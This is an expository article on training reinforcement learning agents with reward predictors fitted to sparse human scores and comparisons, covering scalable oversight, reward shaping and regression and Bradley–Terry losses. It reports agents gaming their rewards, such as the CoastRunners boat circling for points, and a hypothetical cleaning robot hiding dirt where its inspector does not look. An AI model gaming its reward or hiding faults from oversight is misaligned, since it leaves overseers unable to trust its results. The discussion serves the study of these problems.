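# Learning dense reward models from sparse human evaluations in reinforcement learning

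## The problem of training an agent on few human scores

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent receives a number, the reward, that rates what it has just done, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. A formula or an instrument can supply the reward for some tasks, but for others only a person can judge the behaviour, and a person has time to judge far fewer attempts than the agent has to make. Researchers have dealt with this shortage by training a second model, the reward predictor, on the few human judgements they have and using it to supply a reward at every step of the agent's practice. Earlier work had taught agents from human feedback in simple settings. The method took its present form in 2016 and 2017, when researchers looked for ways to make it work for agents that need thousands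 of hours of experience.

### Policies, rewards and returns

The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* is a simulated robot with a torso and two legs that moves in a two-dimensional world. At each step, the agent receives 17 numbers, the positions and velocities of the robot's parts, and outputs six torques, one for each joint. The policy is the rule that turns these numbers into torques. In current work it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters. An episode is one run from the starting position. It ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps of 0.008 seconds each, which is eight seconds of simulated time.

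Walker2D comes with a hand-written reward:

reward = 1 + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques)

The robot earns the 1 for staying upright, and the last term discourages violent movements. A robot that walks at 2 metres per second with every torque at half strength earns 1 + 2 − 0.0015 = 2.9985 on each step. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, which is 2,998.5 here if the robot stays up for all 1,000 steps. Many algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its original value. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field, describes the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over many episodes.

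Walker2D's reward is dense because nearly every step gives information about how well the robot is walking. If a person instead watches the whole eight seconds and gives one grade at the end, the reward is sparse. The grade may rank episodes as well as the formula does, or better, but the agent gets only one number for 6,000 torque values and can't tell from it which of them made the robot stumble.

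A missing reward is a different problem from a sparse one. In a sparse-reward task the agent always receives its reward, but the reward is uninformative most of the time. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates the difference with a toy corridor that has a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end. The agent observes what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. An agent that assumes the best about whatever it has not observed never pushes the button, so it never corrects its estimates and settles for the small coin because it is closer. Adding dense, visible rewards to the empty cells does not solve this problem. Rewards also still count when the agent cannot see them. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the task does not change when a human supervisor leaves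 the room. A training program that recorded a zero for every unwatched episode would therefore give the agent false scores.

An agent that learns to walk from occasional human grades faces two difficulties. Most episodes are never graded, and the rest are graded only at the end.

### Why a person cannot supply the reward directly

An agent usually trains on far more episodes than a person could watch and score. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) reports training runs on standard simulated control tasks with two widely used algorithms, PPO and SAC. Most of the PPO runs took 60 million steps and the SAC runs 5 million, or 60,000 and 5,000 episodes at 1,000 steps each. If each episode lasted eight seconds, watching one run at normal speed would take 133 hours for PPO and 11 for SAC. The experimenters repeated every run with five random seeds, so watching all the runs behind one PPO result would take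 about 670 hours. An easy task may need less training, but watching it would still take longer than an afternoon under any plausible reduction.

Scoring each step is even less practical. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active Reinforcement Learning* that a person cannot give instantaneous rewards to an agent that acts on much shorter time-scales than people do, and Walker2D takes 125 steps per simulated second. Even if the simulation paused for each score, judging 60 million steps at three seconds each would take 50,000 hours.

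Faster simulation makes the mismatch worse. Simulators now run thousands of copies of an environment at once. *XMimic and XSoma* (2026) describes a simulated humanoid that reaches a set target for following walking commands after 0.77 minutes of training on four GPUs. A person could watch only five eight-second episodes in that time.

Watching is also the less time-consuming kind of evaluation. In *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016), Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, said that a good evaluation might take several hours for a decision the machine made in one second. A chess amateur may likewise need much longer to understand a stronger player's move than the player took to make it.

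### Christiano's formulation

In an informal 2016 essay, "Semi-supervised reinforcement learning", Christiano defined the problem of training an agent with few scores. The name comes from semi-supervised learning, where a program learns from a few examples with answers and many without. The agent sees its reward after only some episodes, but the aim is still a policy that does well on all of them.

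The essay allows for two ways of handing out the scores. They may fall on episodes at random, or the agent may request them for the episodes it would learn most from, which raises the further question of how to choose. In both cases the method should be economical with practice and with human time. A simple way to put the two on one scale is to count each episode of practice as one unit and each human score as 1,000:

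cost = N + 1000F

The cost here is N + 1,000F, where N is the number of episodes the agent runs and F is the number a person scores. If the agent runs 10,000 episodes and a person scores 50 of them, the cost is 10,000 + 50,000 = 60,000. If a person scores all 10,000, the cost is 10,000 + 10,000,000 = 10,010,000, about 167 times as much.

Under this formula, the same 60,000 units would cover 59 episodes if a person scored every one. The 9,950 unscored episodes are therefore worthwhile if they teach the agent more than nine extra scored ones would. The obvious baseline is to discard the unscored episodes and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest, but this does badly when the episodes to be scored are chosen at random. Suppose the algorithm needs 10,000 scored episodes and one episode in 200 gets a score. The agent must then run two million episodes, which uses 12 million units in total, more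 than running 10,000 episodes and scoring them all.

The factor of 1,000 is only illustrative, and the right figure depends on how careful the judgement is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives prices for a rough check. Training an agent on an Atari video game for 50 million steps cost about $25 in computing, and 5,000 quick comparisons of short clips cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. One comparison therefore cost about as much as 14 episodes of 1,000 steps. At the same wage, a judgement that takes about four minutes would cost as much as 1,000 such episodes, so the factor is far too low for evaluations that take hours.

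### Scalable oversight

The essay soon became part of a wider research programme. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed five research problems concerning accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour of machine learning systems. One was scalable oversight, the problem of how to get safe behaviour when designers can evaluate the true objective but lack the resources to do so often.

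Amodei and colleagues used the example of an office-cleaning robot. Its designers might want to maximize how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but no one will do that for every training episode. Training therefore relies on signals that are easier to collect, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot that does well on that signal may have pushed the dirt under the rug. Amodei and colleagues saw semi-supervised reinforcement learning as one framework for this problem. The robot could learn from a small number of detailed evaluations which of the easier signals predict the real score, and under what conditions they stop predicting it. They argued that such a robot would have no reason to hide a mess, since hiding it only breaks the link between the user's immediate reaction and the real score. This argument depends on their proviso that the rare evaluation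 is reliable, because if the inspector never looks under the rug, the robot still has an incentive to hide dirt there.

Christiano's essay suggested several ways to learn from the unscored episodes, among them estimating an episode's total reward and estimating the reward of each step. Amodei and colleagues, who say that their discussion draws heavily on the essay, give a similar list:

- Fit a model that predicts the reward of a whole episode, and use its estimate in place of the missing score, with less weight than a real score would get.
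- Fit a model that predicts the reward at each step, and add up its outputs where a total is wanted.
- Improve the predictor with the standard techniques of semi-supervised or active learning, for instance by requesting a score when something notable happens.
- Use unscored episodes to improve value estimates. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there on, and it equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. An unscored episode still shows which state follows which.
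- Use unscored episodes to learn a model of how the environment responds to actions, for algorithms that plan with such a model.

A model can predict the total score of an episode that no person scored, but the walking robot still gets only one number for eight seconds of movement. Predicting a reward for each step also makes the reward dense. This is harder because people have judged only longer stretches, so the model must work out from those judgements what each step was worth.

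*Concrete Problems* proposed experiments on this but reported none. The first was to balance a pole on a cart when only a random 10% of episodes carry a reward, and the paper called success quite likely. It also noted that many existing algorithms already fit estimators much like reward predictors, which was a reason to expect the approach to be feasible.

### A variant with reward in some settings only

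Later in 2016, *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu et al., 2016) used the term "semi-supervised reinforcement learning" for a somewhat different problem, in which the reward is available in some settings and absent in others. A car might learn on closed courses, where instruments or a supervisor can rate its driving, and then have to keep learning on public roads without those ratings. The agent can collect as much scored experience as it needs on the closed courses, so scored experience is limited in variety rather than amount.

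Finn and colleagues' method, S3G, first trains a policy with ordinary reinforcement learning in settings where the reward is available, and records episodes of that policy. In the settings without reward, the program then alternates between adjusting a reward predictor and training a new policy on the predicted reward. To adjust the predictor, Finn and colleagues treat the recorded episodes as examples of good behaviour. They assume that an episode with total reward R occurs among them with probability exp(R)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible episodes. Making the recorded episodes as probable as possible under this formula raises their predicted reward relative to that of other episodes, including the new policy's attempts. The program uses those attempts to estimate Z.

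They compared S3G with three alternatives on simulated robots: the original policy unchanged, a policy trained with a reward predictor fitted directly to the known rewards (reward regression), and a policy with access to the true reward everywhere. The percentages are success rates over a wide range of settings.

| Task | Original policy | Reward regression | S3G | True reward everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
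| Point robot steering round a taller obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Two-link arm with a wider range of masses | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Cheetah-like robot jumping a higher wall | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

On a fourth task, in which an arm located its target from a camera image, S3G raised success from 69% to 92%. Each figure in the table averages only three random seeds, and the rewards came from formulas in the simulator, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of human error. The most useful result for later work is that reward regression, in which the agent practiced on the predicted reward, did worse than no further practice on two of the three tasks. Finn and colleagues had warned that a predictor fitted in one range of situations may fail in another, and S3G's advantage is that it also learns from the new situations. Training on the true reward did worse than S3G on two tasks,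 which they attribute to the learned reward being easier to learn from.

By 2017, Christiano and colleagues had trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. They did this by fitting a reward predictor to human comparisons of short clips. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) then made learning a reward function from user feedback the first half of a research programme.

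### The two jobs of a reward predictor

The predictor mainly supplies the reward during training, so that the agent can learn from episodes nobody has watched. It can also estimate how good a policy is, which is especially useful when there are few scores. If 50 scores are spread evenly over 10,000 episodes, only one falls in the latest 200. One score is not enough to tell whether the robot walks better than it did a thousand episodes ago, but the average predicted return over all 200 might be.

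Training a policy and measuring its quality tolerate different errors. If a predictor overstates every step's reward by 0.5 in a version of Walker2D where every episode runs its full 1,000 steps, each return comes out 500 too high. The order of the policies is unchanged, so training proceeds as it would with the correct reward. But the estimate of a policy's average return stays 500 too high no matter how many unscored episodes go into it, unless someone uses the scored episodes to correct it.

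## Hand-written shaping rewards and their failures

In reward shaping, a designer makes a sparse reward dense by adding hand-written rewards. An untrained agent acts almost at random, so a robot arm that earns 1 for opening a cabinet and 0 otherwise may run thousands of episodes without earning anything. Until it succeeds once, all its attempts score the same. An extra reward for moving the hand towards the handle gives the agent something to improve from the first episode. In the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn that turning a vague aim into an exact formula takes experts a lot of work, and that a poor formula can lead to unpredictable behaviour.

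*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that two standard textbooks advise designers to reward what they want the agent to achieve, not how they think it should behave. The algorithm maximizes the sum of all rewards, so if the agent can collect a shaping reward often enough, that reward outweighs the one for reaching the goal.

### Loops, weights and stand-in measures

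In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal and did not penalize it for moving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

If an agent riding a bicycle is rewarded for moving closer to a goal but not penalised for moving away, it can earn more by circling than by reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the agent earns 1 for each metre it gets closer. Riding straight there earns 1,000. Riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the agent about 60 metres closer on one half of the lap and takes it the same distance away on the other half, with no penalty. Each lap therefore earns about 60, and 17 laps earn about 1,020.

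OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar loop in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players. The researchers had used the game's own score as the reward, with no added shaping term, and had assumed it would reflect progress in the race.

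The size of each term also matters. A Walker2D robot that stands still for all 1,000 steps earns a reward of about 1,000. One that walks at 2 metres per second earns about 3 per step, so it must stay up for 334 steps to earn more than it would by standing. If the designer raised the bonus for staying upright from 1 to 10 per step, standing would earn about 10,000 and walking about 12 per step, so the robot would have to walk for 834 steps. An agent that still falls often would then earn more reward by standing still.

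Designers also choose some quantities because they are easy to measure. A common one is the straight-line distance to a goal. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, notes that an agent can rarely take a straight path, so this distance misstates its progress. A robot behind a wall may have to move away from the goal to reach the door. Measuring distance along the route solves that problem but not others. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and never starts the rest. Both cover 50% of the route on average, but a commuter would much prefer the second.

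### Potential-based shaping

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to add shaping rewards without changing which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides that shares its title with their paper, explains the method. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher for more promising states. A step from s to s′ then earns the ordinary reward plus

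F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In potential-based shaping, the agent gains reward when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which studies walking robots, contrasts this with ordinary shaping, which rewards the robot at every step for how good its current state is.

To see why the best policy stays the same, take an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

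[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). Every later potential cancels in the same way except the last, which leaves

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential of every end state to zero, the first term vanishes too:

shaped return = ordinary return − Φ(s₀)

The policy does not influence the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's average return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

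The condition on end states is necessary because an agent could otherwise gain γ^T Φ(s_T) by ending the episode in a state with high potential, for example by falling over just short of the goal. If a time limit ends the episode, the designer can make the potential depend on time as well and set it to zero at the last step, and the terms still cancel. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, credits this extension to Devlin and Kudenko (2012). The notes also mention a partial converse by Ng and colleagues, which states that under an assumption about how the environment behaves, no other kind of added reward is sure to preserve the best policies.

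Klassen gives a small example without discounting. A bicycle starts at the first of four places in a row, and the goal lies beyond the fourth. Each move between neighbouring places gives a reward of −1, and the move into the goal gives 100, so the shortest ride totals 100 − 3 = 97. If the designer adds 3 for each forward move between places, moving forward gives −1 + 3 = 2 and moving back still gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it rides from the first place to the second and back. With 1,000 moves, it can make this round trip 498 times and still reach the goal with the last four moves.

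Suppose potential-based shaping gives the four places potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0, and the goal a potential of 0. A forward move still earns 2, but a backward move now loses 4, so each lap loses 2 overall, as it did under the original reward.

| Reward | Shortest ride | 498 laps, then the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97 | −899 |
| Extra 3 for each forward move | 106 | 604 |
| Potential-based | 106 | −890 |

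The potential-based returns are both 9 higher than the original ones, because the starting place has a potential of −9.

The theorem holds for every Φ, so it doesn't help a designer choose a good one. In principle, the ideal potential of a state is the highest return the agent can still get from there, but a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task. In the example, this potential is 97, 98, 99 and 100 for the four places. A forward move then earns −1 + 98 − 97 = 0, the move into the goal earns 100 − 100 = 0, and any backward move earns −2, so the agent learns immediately whether a move was right.

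In practice, the designer has to estimate each state's potential. In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, an agent crossed a grid with a reward of −1 per step, and its moves went in the intended direction about 80% of the time. They estimated the steps remaining as the grid distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of this number as the potential. In the far corner of a 10-by-10 grid, 18 steps from the goal, the potential is −22.5. Such an estimate is much harder to write from the joint angles and velocities of a walking robot.

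A poor potential can slow learning even though the best policy is unchanged. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that, for several common algorithms, adding a potential-based reward is equivalent to using the potential as the initial estimate of each state's value. A misleading potential therefore acts like a bad initial estimate, which the agent has to unlearn.

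### Rewards in published driving research

Knox and colleagues examined the rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them in detail, usually with help from the researchers who designed the rewards. They judged that 13 of the 19 used shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles or steering straight. Each of these can discourage good driving in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the 13 were among the ten studied in detail, and none of the eight described its shaping rewards separately from its true reward or discussed a guarantee such as the one that potential-based shaping offers.

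They then calculated the return of two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. They could do this for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

A reward can rank these two trips correctly and still tolerate far too much risk. Suppose a completed 10-kilometre trip earns 100, spread evenly over the route, a crash costs 100, and a parked car earns 0. A crash halfway earns 50 − 100 = −50, which is rightly worse than parking. If p is the probability of completing the trip, driving and parking have the same expected return when

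100p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 1/3. At that rate the car crashes on two trips out of three and drives 20 kilometres in the process, or one crash every 10 kilometres. Any car safer than that would earn more by driving than by staying parked. To require 100,000 kilometres between crashes, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 100 to 1,000,000.

Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for the nine rewards and compared it with human drivers' crash rates. Even the strictest reward would favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Their estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, since they multiplied that age group's crash rate by 37, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing game, but these caveats explain little of the factor of 2,000.

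Low crash penalties have a practical advantage early in training, when an agent crashes so often that a realistic penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest that designers could start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent's driving improves, so that training ends with the correct trade-off.

Eight research teams working on autonomous driving were asked how they had designed their rewards, and all had used trial and error. They trained an agent, watched it, and changed the reward's terms or weights until they were satisfied. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that research in the field still paid too little attention to reward design.

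### An experiment on trial and error

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that designing rewards by trial and error is also common outside driving. Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92% had done so for their most recent reward. They then gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, an hour to design a reward for a small grid world.

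The grid has food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Each participant chose an algorithm and its settings and assigned a reward to each of four conditions: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

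The task did not need shaping, because every available algorithm could learn from a reward of 1 for each step without hunger. Even so, 97% of the participants used shaping, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for the task in at least some layouts of the grid. Many of these mistakes were easy to miss because they depended on the layout. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were correct, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

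One participant assigned −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and 1 to being neither. These values seem to rank the conditions sensibly, but if the food is nine steps from the water, the best policy is never to eat. Even if the agent does not get thirsty on the way, it earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 walking to the food, about 10 while it eats for ten steps, and −9 walking back hungry and thirsty. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 on most steps.

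Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the participants judged conditions one at a time, and they consider this the main cause of the incorrect rewards. An algorithm adds up rewards over time, so a mildly good condition that the agent can stay in may be worth more than a very good one that it has to leave.

Trial and error also led participants to fit their rewards to one algorithm. Booth and colleagues retrained agents with every reward the participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of the three algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that kept a DDQN agent free of hunger for 138,092 of a million training steps, and submitted one that did so for only 1,031.

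In a separate experiment without participants, Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 rewards for the same task. Changing the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8 almost completely changed the ranking of the rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. All of these results come from one toy task, and the effect could be weaker elsewhere. Booth and colleagues recommend that designers write two rewards, one to define the task and one to help the algorithm learn.

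### Task performance as a constraint

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, use two separate rewards in their method, HEPO. The task reward measures the result, such as whether the cabinet is open, and the hand-written shaping reward provides guidance along the way. J(π) is the average return of a policy π under the task reward, and H(π) is its average return under the shaping reward. HEPO trains two policies at the same time. One, π_H, learns from the shaping reward alone. The other, π, learns from both rewards and has to do at least as well on the task:

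maximize J(π) + H(π) subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

To enforce the constraint, the program trains π on a per-step reward of (1 + α) × task reward + shaping reward. It raises α when π does worse on the task than π_H and lowers it, though never below zero, when π does better. Each policy runs half of the episodes and both learn from all of them, so the method needs no more episodes than ordinary training.

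Lee and colleagues first tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks, using the shaping rewards that came with the tasks. HEPO had a 62% probability of doing better than ordinary PPO training on the shaping reward alone.

For a second test, twelve graduate students with varying experience in robotics and machine learning wrote shaping rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Some tried out their rewards with HEPO and others with PPO, so that the rewards would not all suit the same algorithm. Lee and colleagues then trained both algorithms on all twelve rewards. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and PPO with the original, carefully tuned reward scores 1, HEPO averaged 0.94 over the middle half of its runs and PPO averaged 0.44. HEPO did significantly better on nine of the twelve. Two students made the basic mistake of giving the distance term the wrong sign, which rewarded the arm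 for moving away from the cabinet.

Potential-based shaping scored 0.00 in the same test, but this is weak evidence against it because Lee and colleagues used the shaping reward itself as the potential. A good potential estimates the return still to come, whereas the shaping reward rates the current step. The result does illustrate that shaping can preserve the best policy without helping the agent find it.

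HEPO isn't guaranteed to reach the best policy, and it still depends on the quality of the shaping reward. Across the twelve rewards, its scores had a correlation of 0.9 with PPO's. It also needs to measure the task reward throughout training. A simulator can check in every episode whether a cabinet is open. If only a person can judge whether an episode went well, the program has few values for estimating J(π) and J(π_H), so it can't reliably check whether the policy meets the constraint.

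### What a learned reward would change

A reward predictor fitted to human judgements could remove several of these problems. A person who sees a boat going round in a lagoon can give it a low score without knowing which part of the reward formula is at fault, and OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of such feedback might have prevented the behaviour. The person also does not have to convert speed, comfort and safety into a common unit or choose their weights. But the designer may still have to choose which quantities to include. As Knox and colleagues note, older methods learned only the weights for a list of quantities that someone had picked in advance, and a neural network could avoid this step. Yu and colleagues describe language models that write reward functions for the designer.

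The agent would still add up its rewards, so if a predictor rates a harmless condition slightly too high, the agent may stay in it or keep returning to it, just as it might under a hand-written formula. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* analyses mathematically the risk that training can exploit such errors. Potential-based shaping does not prevent this, because its guarantee concerns rewards added to the true reward, and the predictor replaces the true reward.

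People who give feedback may also ignore how rewards accumulate, as people who write formulas do. Booth and colleagues cite earlier research in which non-experts who trained agents with feedback largely did this. Asking people to score whole episodes should reduce the problem, but the predictor then has to estimate each step's contribution.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) shows that even unlimited judgements may not determine a single reward. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because two rewards that differ only by a potential-based term have the same optimal policies. Rewards that differ in other ways can fit the same judgements but lead to different behaviour.

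A learned reward is also hard to check. Knox and colleagues see no obvious way to evaluate one without already knowing the true reward, which nobody has written down for tasks such as driving. Their tests for hand-written rewards can still catch some errors in a learned one. For example, a designer can check whether the learned reward gives a higher return to a trip that ends in a crash or to leaving the car parked.

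## Fitting a reward predictor to scores, ratings and comparisons

To fit a reward predictor, the training program sums the predictor's outputs over each clip a person watched and compares this total, the predicted return, with the person's judgement. A loss function measures the mismatch, and training adjusts the predictor's parameters to reduce it. The choice of loss depends on whether the person gave a score out of ten, a grade such as "good", or a choice between two clips. Each loss also assumes something about how the person reached the judgement, and the predictor can learn inaccurate rewards if that assumption is false.

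### Least squares on episode scores

The simplest approach treats a score as a noisy measurement of the episode's return. El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each state s by a list of measured features φ(s) and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, θ·φ(s). The return of an episode is then the same weighted sum of the features' discounted totals, μ = Σ γ^t φ(s_t). Given n episodes with scores v₁ to v_n, the program chooses the weights θ that minimize

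(1/n) Σ (v_i − θ·μ_i)²

This is ordinary linear regression, which has an exact solution.

Suppose a person watches three eight-second episodes of a walking robot and scores each out of ten. The features are whether the robot is upright and how fast it moves forward. Summed over an episode without discounting, they give the seconds spent upright and the metres covered.

| Episode | Seconds upright | Metres covered | Score | Fitted score |
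|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 2 | 1.9 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 5 | 4.5 |
| C | 8 | 12 | 7 | 7.3 |

Fitting episodes A and B alone would give weights of exactly 0.25 per second and 0.5 per metre, which predict a score of 8 for C. Fitting all three by least squares gives about 0.24 and 0.45. The program can now reward single steps. For example, a robot that stays upright and moves 0.016 metres in a 0.008-second step earns about 0.009.

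The method assumes that a person's score is the sum of the rewards at each step of the episode, plus errors that average out to zero. This assumption fails if the person grades by the worst moment. It also fails if they grade the general quality of the walk. An eight-second walk would then get the same grade as an equally good four-second walk, but the formula predicts twice the score.

El Asri and colleagues show that, if the assumption holds, the squared error of the learned reward shrinks roughly in proportion to σ²d/n, where σ² is the variance of the scoring errors, d the number of features and n the number of scored episodes. Doubling the number of features therefore requires about twice as many scores for the same error. The error is larger when the scored episodes resemble one another, because the regression can't separate the effects of features that always occur together. Their bound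 on the squared loss in the final policy's value has an additional factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for γ = 0.99. This is a worst-case bound, and typical losses may be far smaller.

El Asri and colleagues tested the score-based method on 50 randomly generated tasks with 100 states each. A scripted scorer added random errors with a standard deviation of 1 to the true returns, which lay between 0 and 10, and rounded the results to whole numbers. The error of the resulting policies fell steadily as the number of scored episodes rose from 100 to 1,000, even though an agent acting at random had produced all the episodes. They also ran two methods that learn from demonstrations without scores. With 500 episodes, one matched the score-based method only if the demonstrator acted optimally in about 55% of the states, and the other only if it did so in about 80%.

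In a more practical test, they trained a telephone-style dialogue system to arrange appointments. Users had rated recorded dialogues from 1 to 10, and a statistical model fitted to these ratings scored new, simulated ones. After learning from 1,500 scored dialogues, the system reached an average score of 8.45, compared with 8.27 for a hand-written policy. It needed 4.8 turns per dialogue instead of 6.5, but scored lower on task completion, at 0.79 compared with 0.88. The same rating model was used for both training and the final evaluation, so the test can't show whether real users would have accepted less task completion in exchange for shorter dialogues.

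Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016), in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, studied the same regression and derived a bound that a designer can partly calculate after training. Let δ be the largest error in any human score and ε the largest difference between a given score and the fitted one. Under a condition on the scored episodes, the policy that is best for the learned reward falls short of the truly best policy by at most

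2(δ + ε)

If rounding causes errors of up to 0.5 and the fit adds errors of up to 0.3, the value estimated from the learned reward is off by at most 0.8 for any policy that meets the condition. The estimate may be 0.8 too low for the best policy and 0.8 too high for a worse one, so the agent loses at most 1.6 by choosing the worse one.

The condition is that the average feature totals of each of the two policies equal some weighted average of the scored episodes' feature totals. This condition usually fails early in training. If the robot never covers more than 5 metres in any scored episode and a good policy covers 20, the program has to extrapolate by a factor of at least four, and the bound on the misjudgement grows at least fourfold.

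The regression also has a unique solution only if there are at least as many independent episodes as features. When there were fewer, Burchfiel and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the weights (the LASSO method), which sets most of them to zero. In a navigation task on a satellite image with five terrain features, nine randomly generated episodes were enough to learn a policy almost 0.8 times as good as the best one, even with errors of up to 100% in the scores. With 30 episodes and only five possible scores, the policy was more than 0.8 times as good as the best one. A scripted scorer gave the scores in both tests.

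These guarantees depend on a short list of hand-chosen features. A neural network does not need such a list, but it has far more parameters than there are scores, so many networks fit the scores equally well.

### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

A person who chooses between two clips gives the program no number to fit. Christiano and colleagues instead used the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted returns of two clips, the model gives the probability that a person prefers the first as

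P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The probability depends only on the difference between R₁ and R₂. Equal returns give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

The loss for each comparison is the negative log of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. If the first clip's predicted return is higher by 1, the loss is 0.31 when the person prefers that clip and 1.31 when they prefer the other. Training therefore raises the predicted return of clips that people choose and lowers that of clips they reject. When a person calls two clips equally good, the program gives each possible choice a weight of one half in the loss. It discards pairs that the person cannot compare.

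People sometimes press the wrong button even when the better clip is obvious. Under the plain formula, one mistake on a pair with a difference of 10 adds 10 to the loss, about as much as 32 correct answers at a difference of 1. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. The new probability never falls below 5%, so no answer can add more than about 3 to the loss.

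Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the reward. Adding 1 to the reward of every step raises the returns of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted preference probabilities don't change. Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled the predictor's outputs to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before they trained the policy. The level matters in a task like Walker2D, where a fall ends the episode, because an extra 1 per step encourages the robot to stay up, while an extra −1 encourages it to fall early. Their versions of the tasks didn't have this problem because they had removed such early endings to avoid giving the agent information about the task that no person had provided.

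The model also assumes that people add up the reward over a clip, regardless of when it occurs. Two clips usually start from different states, so a person may prefer the one in which the robot was already running at the start. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that these different starting states make the answers harder to interpret, but the method still worked with contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm.

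### Exact totals against comparisons

Christiano and colleagues also tested whether fitting numerical scores would have worked better than fitting comparisons. They replaced the comparisons with each segment's true total reward, supplied by a script, and fitted the predictor to these totals by least squares. In the simulated robot tasks, with 700 labels and five runs per task, comparisons worked much better. In the Atari games, with 5,500 labels, the two methods often gave quite different results, but neither was consistently better.

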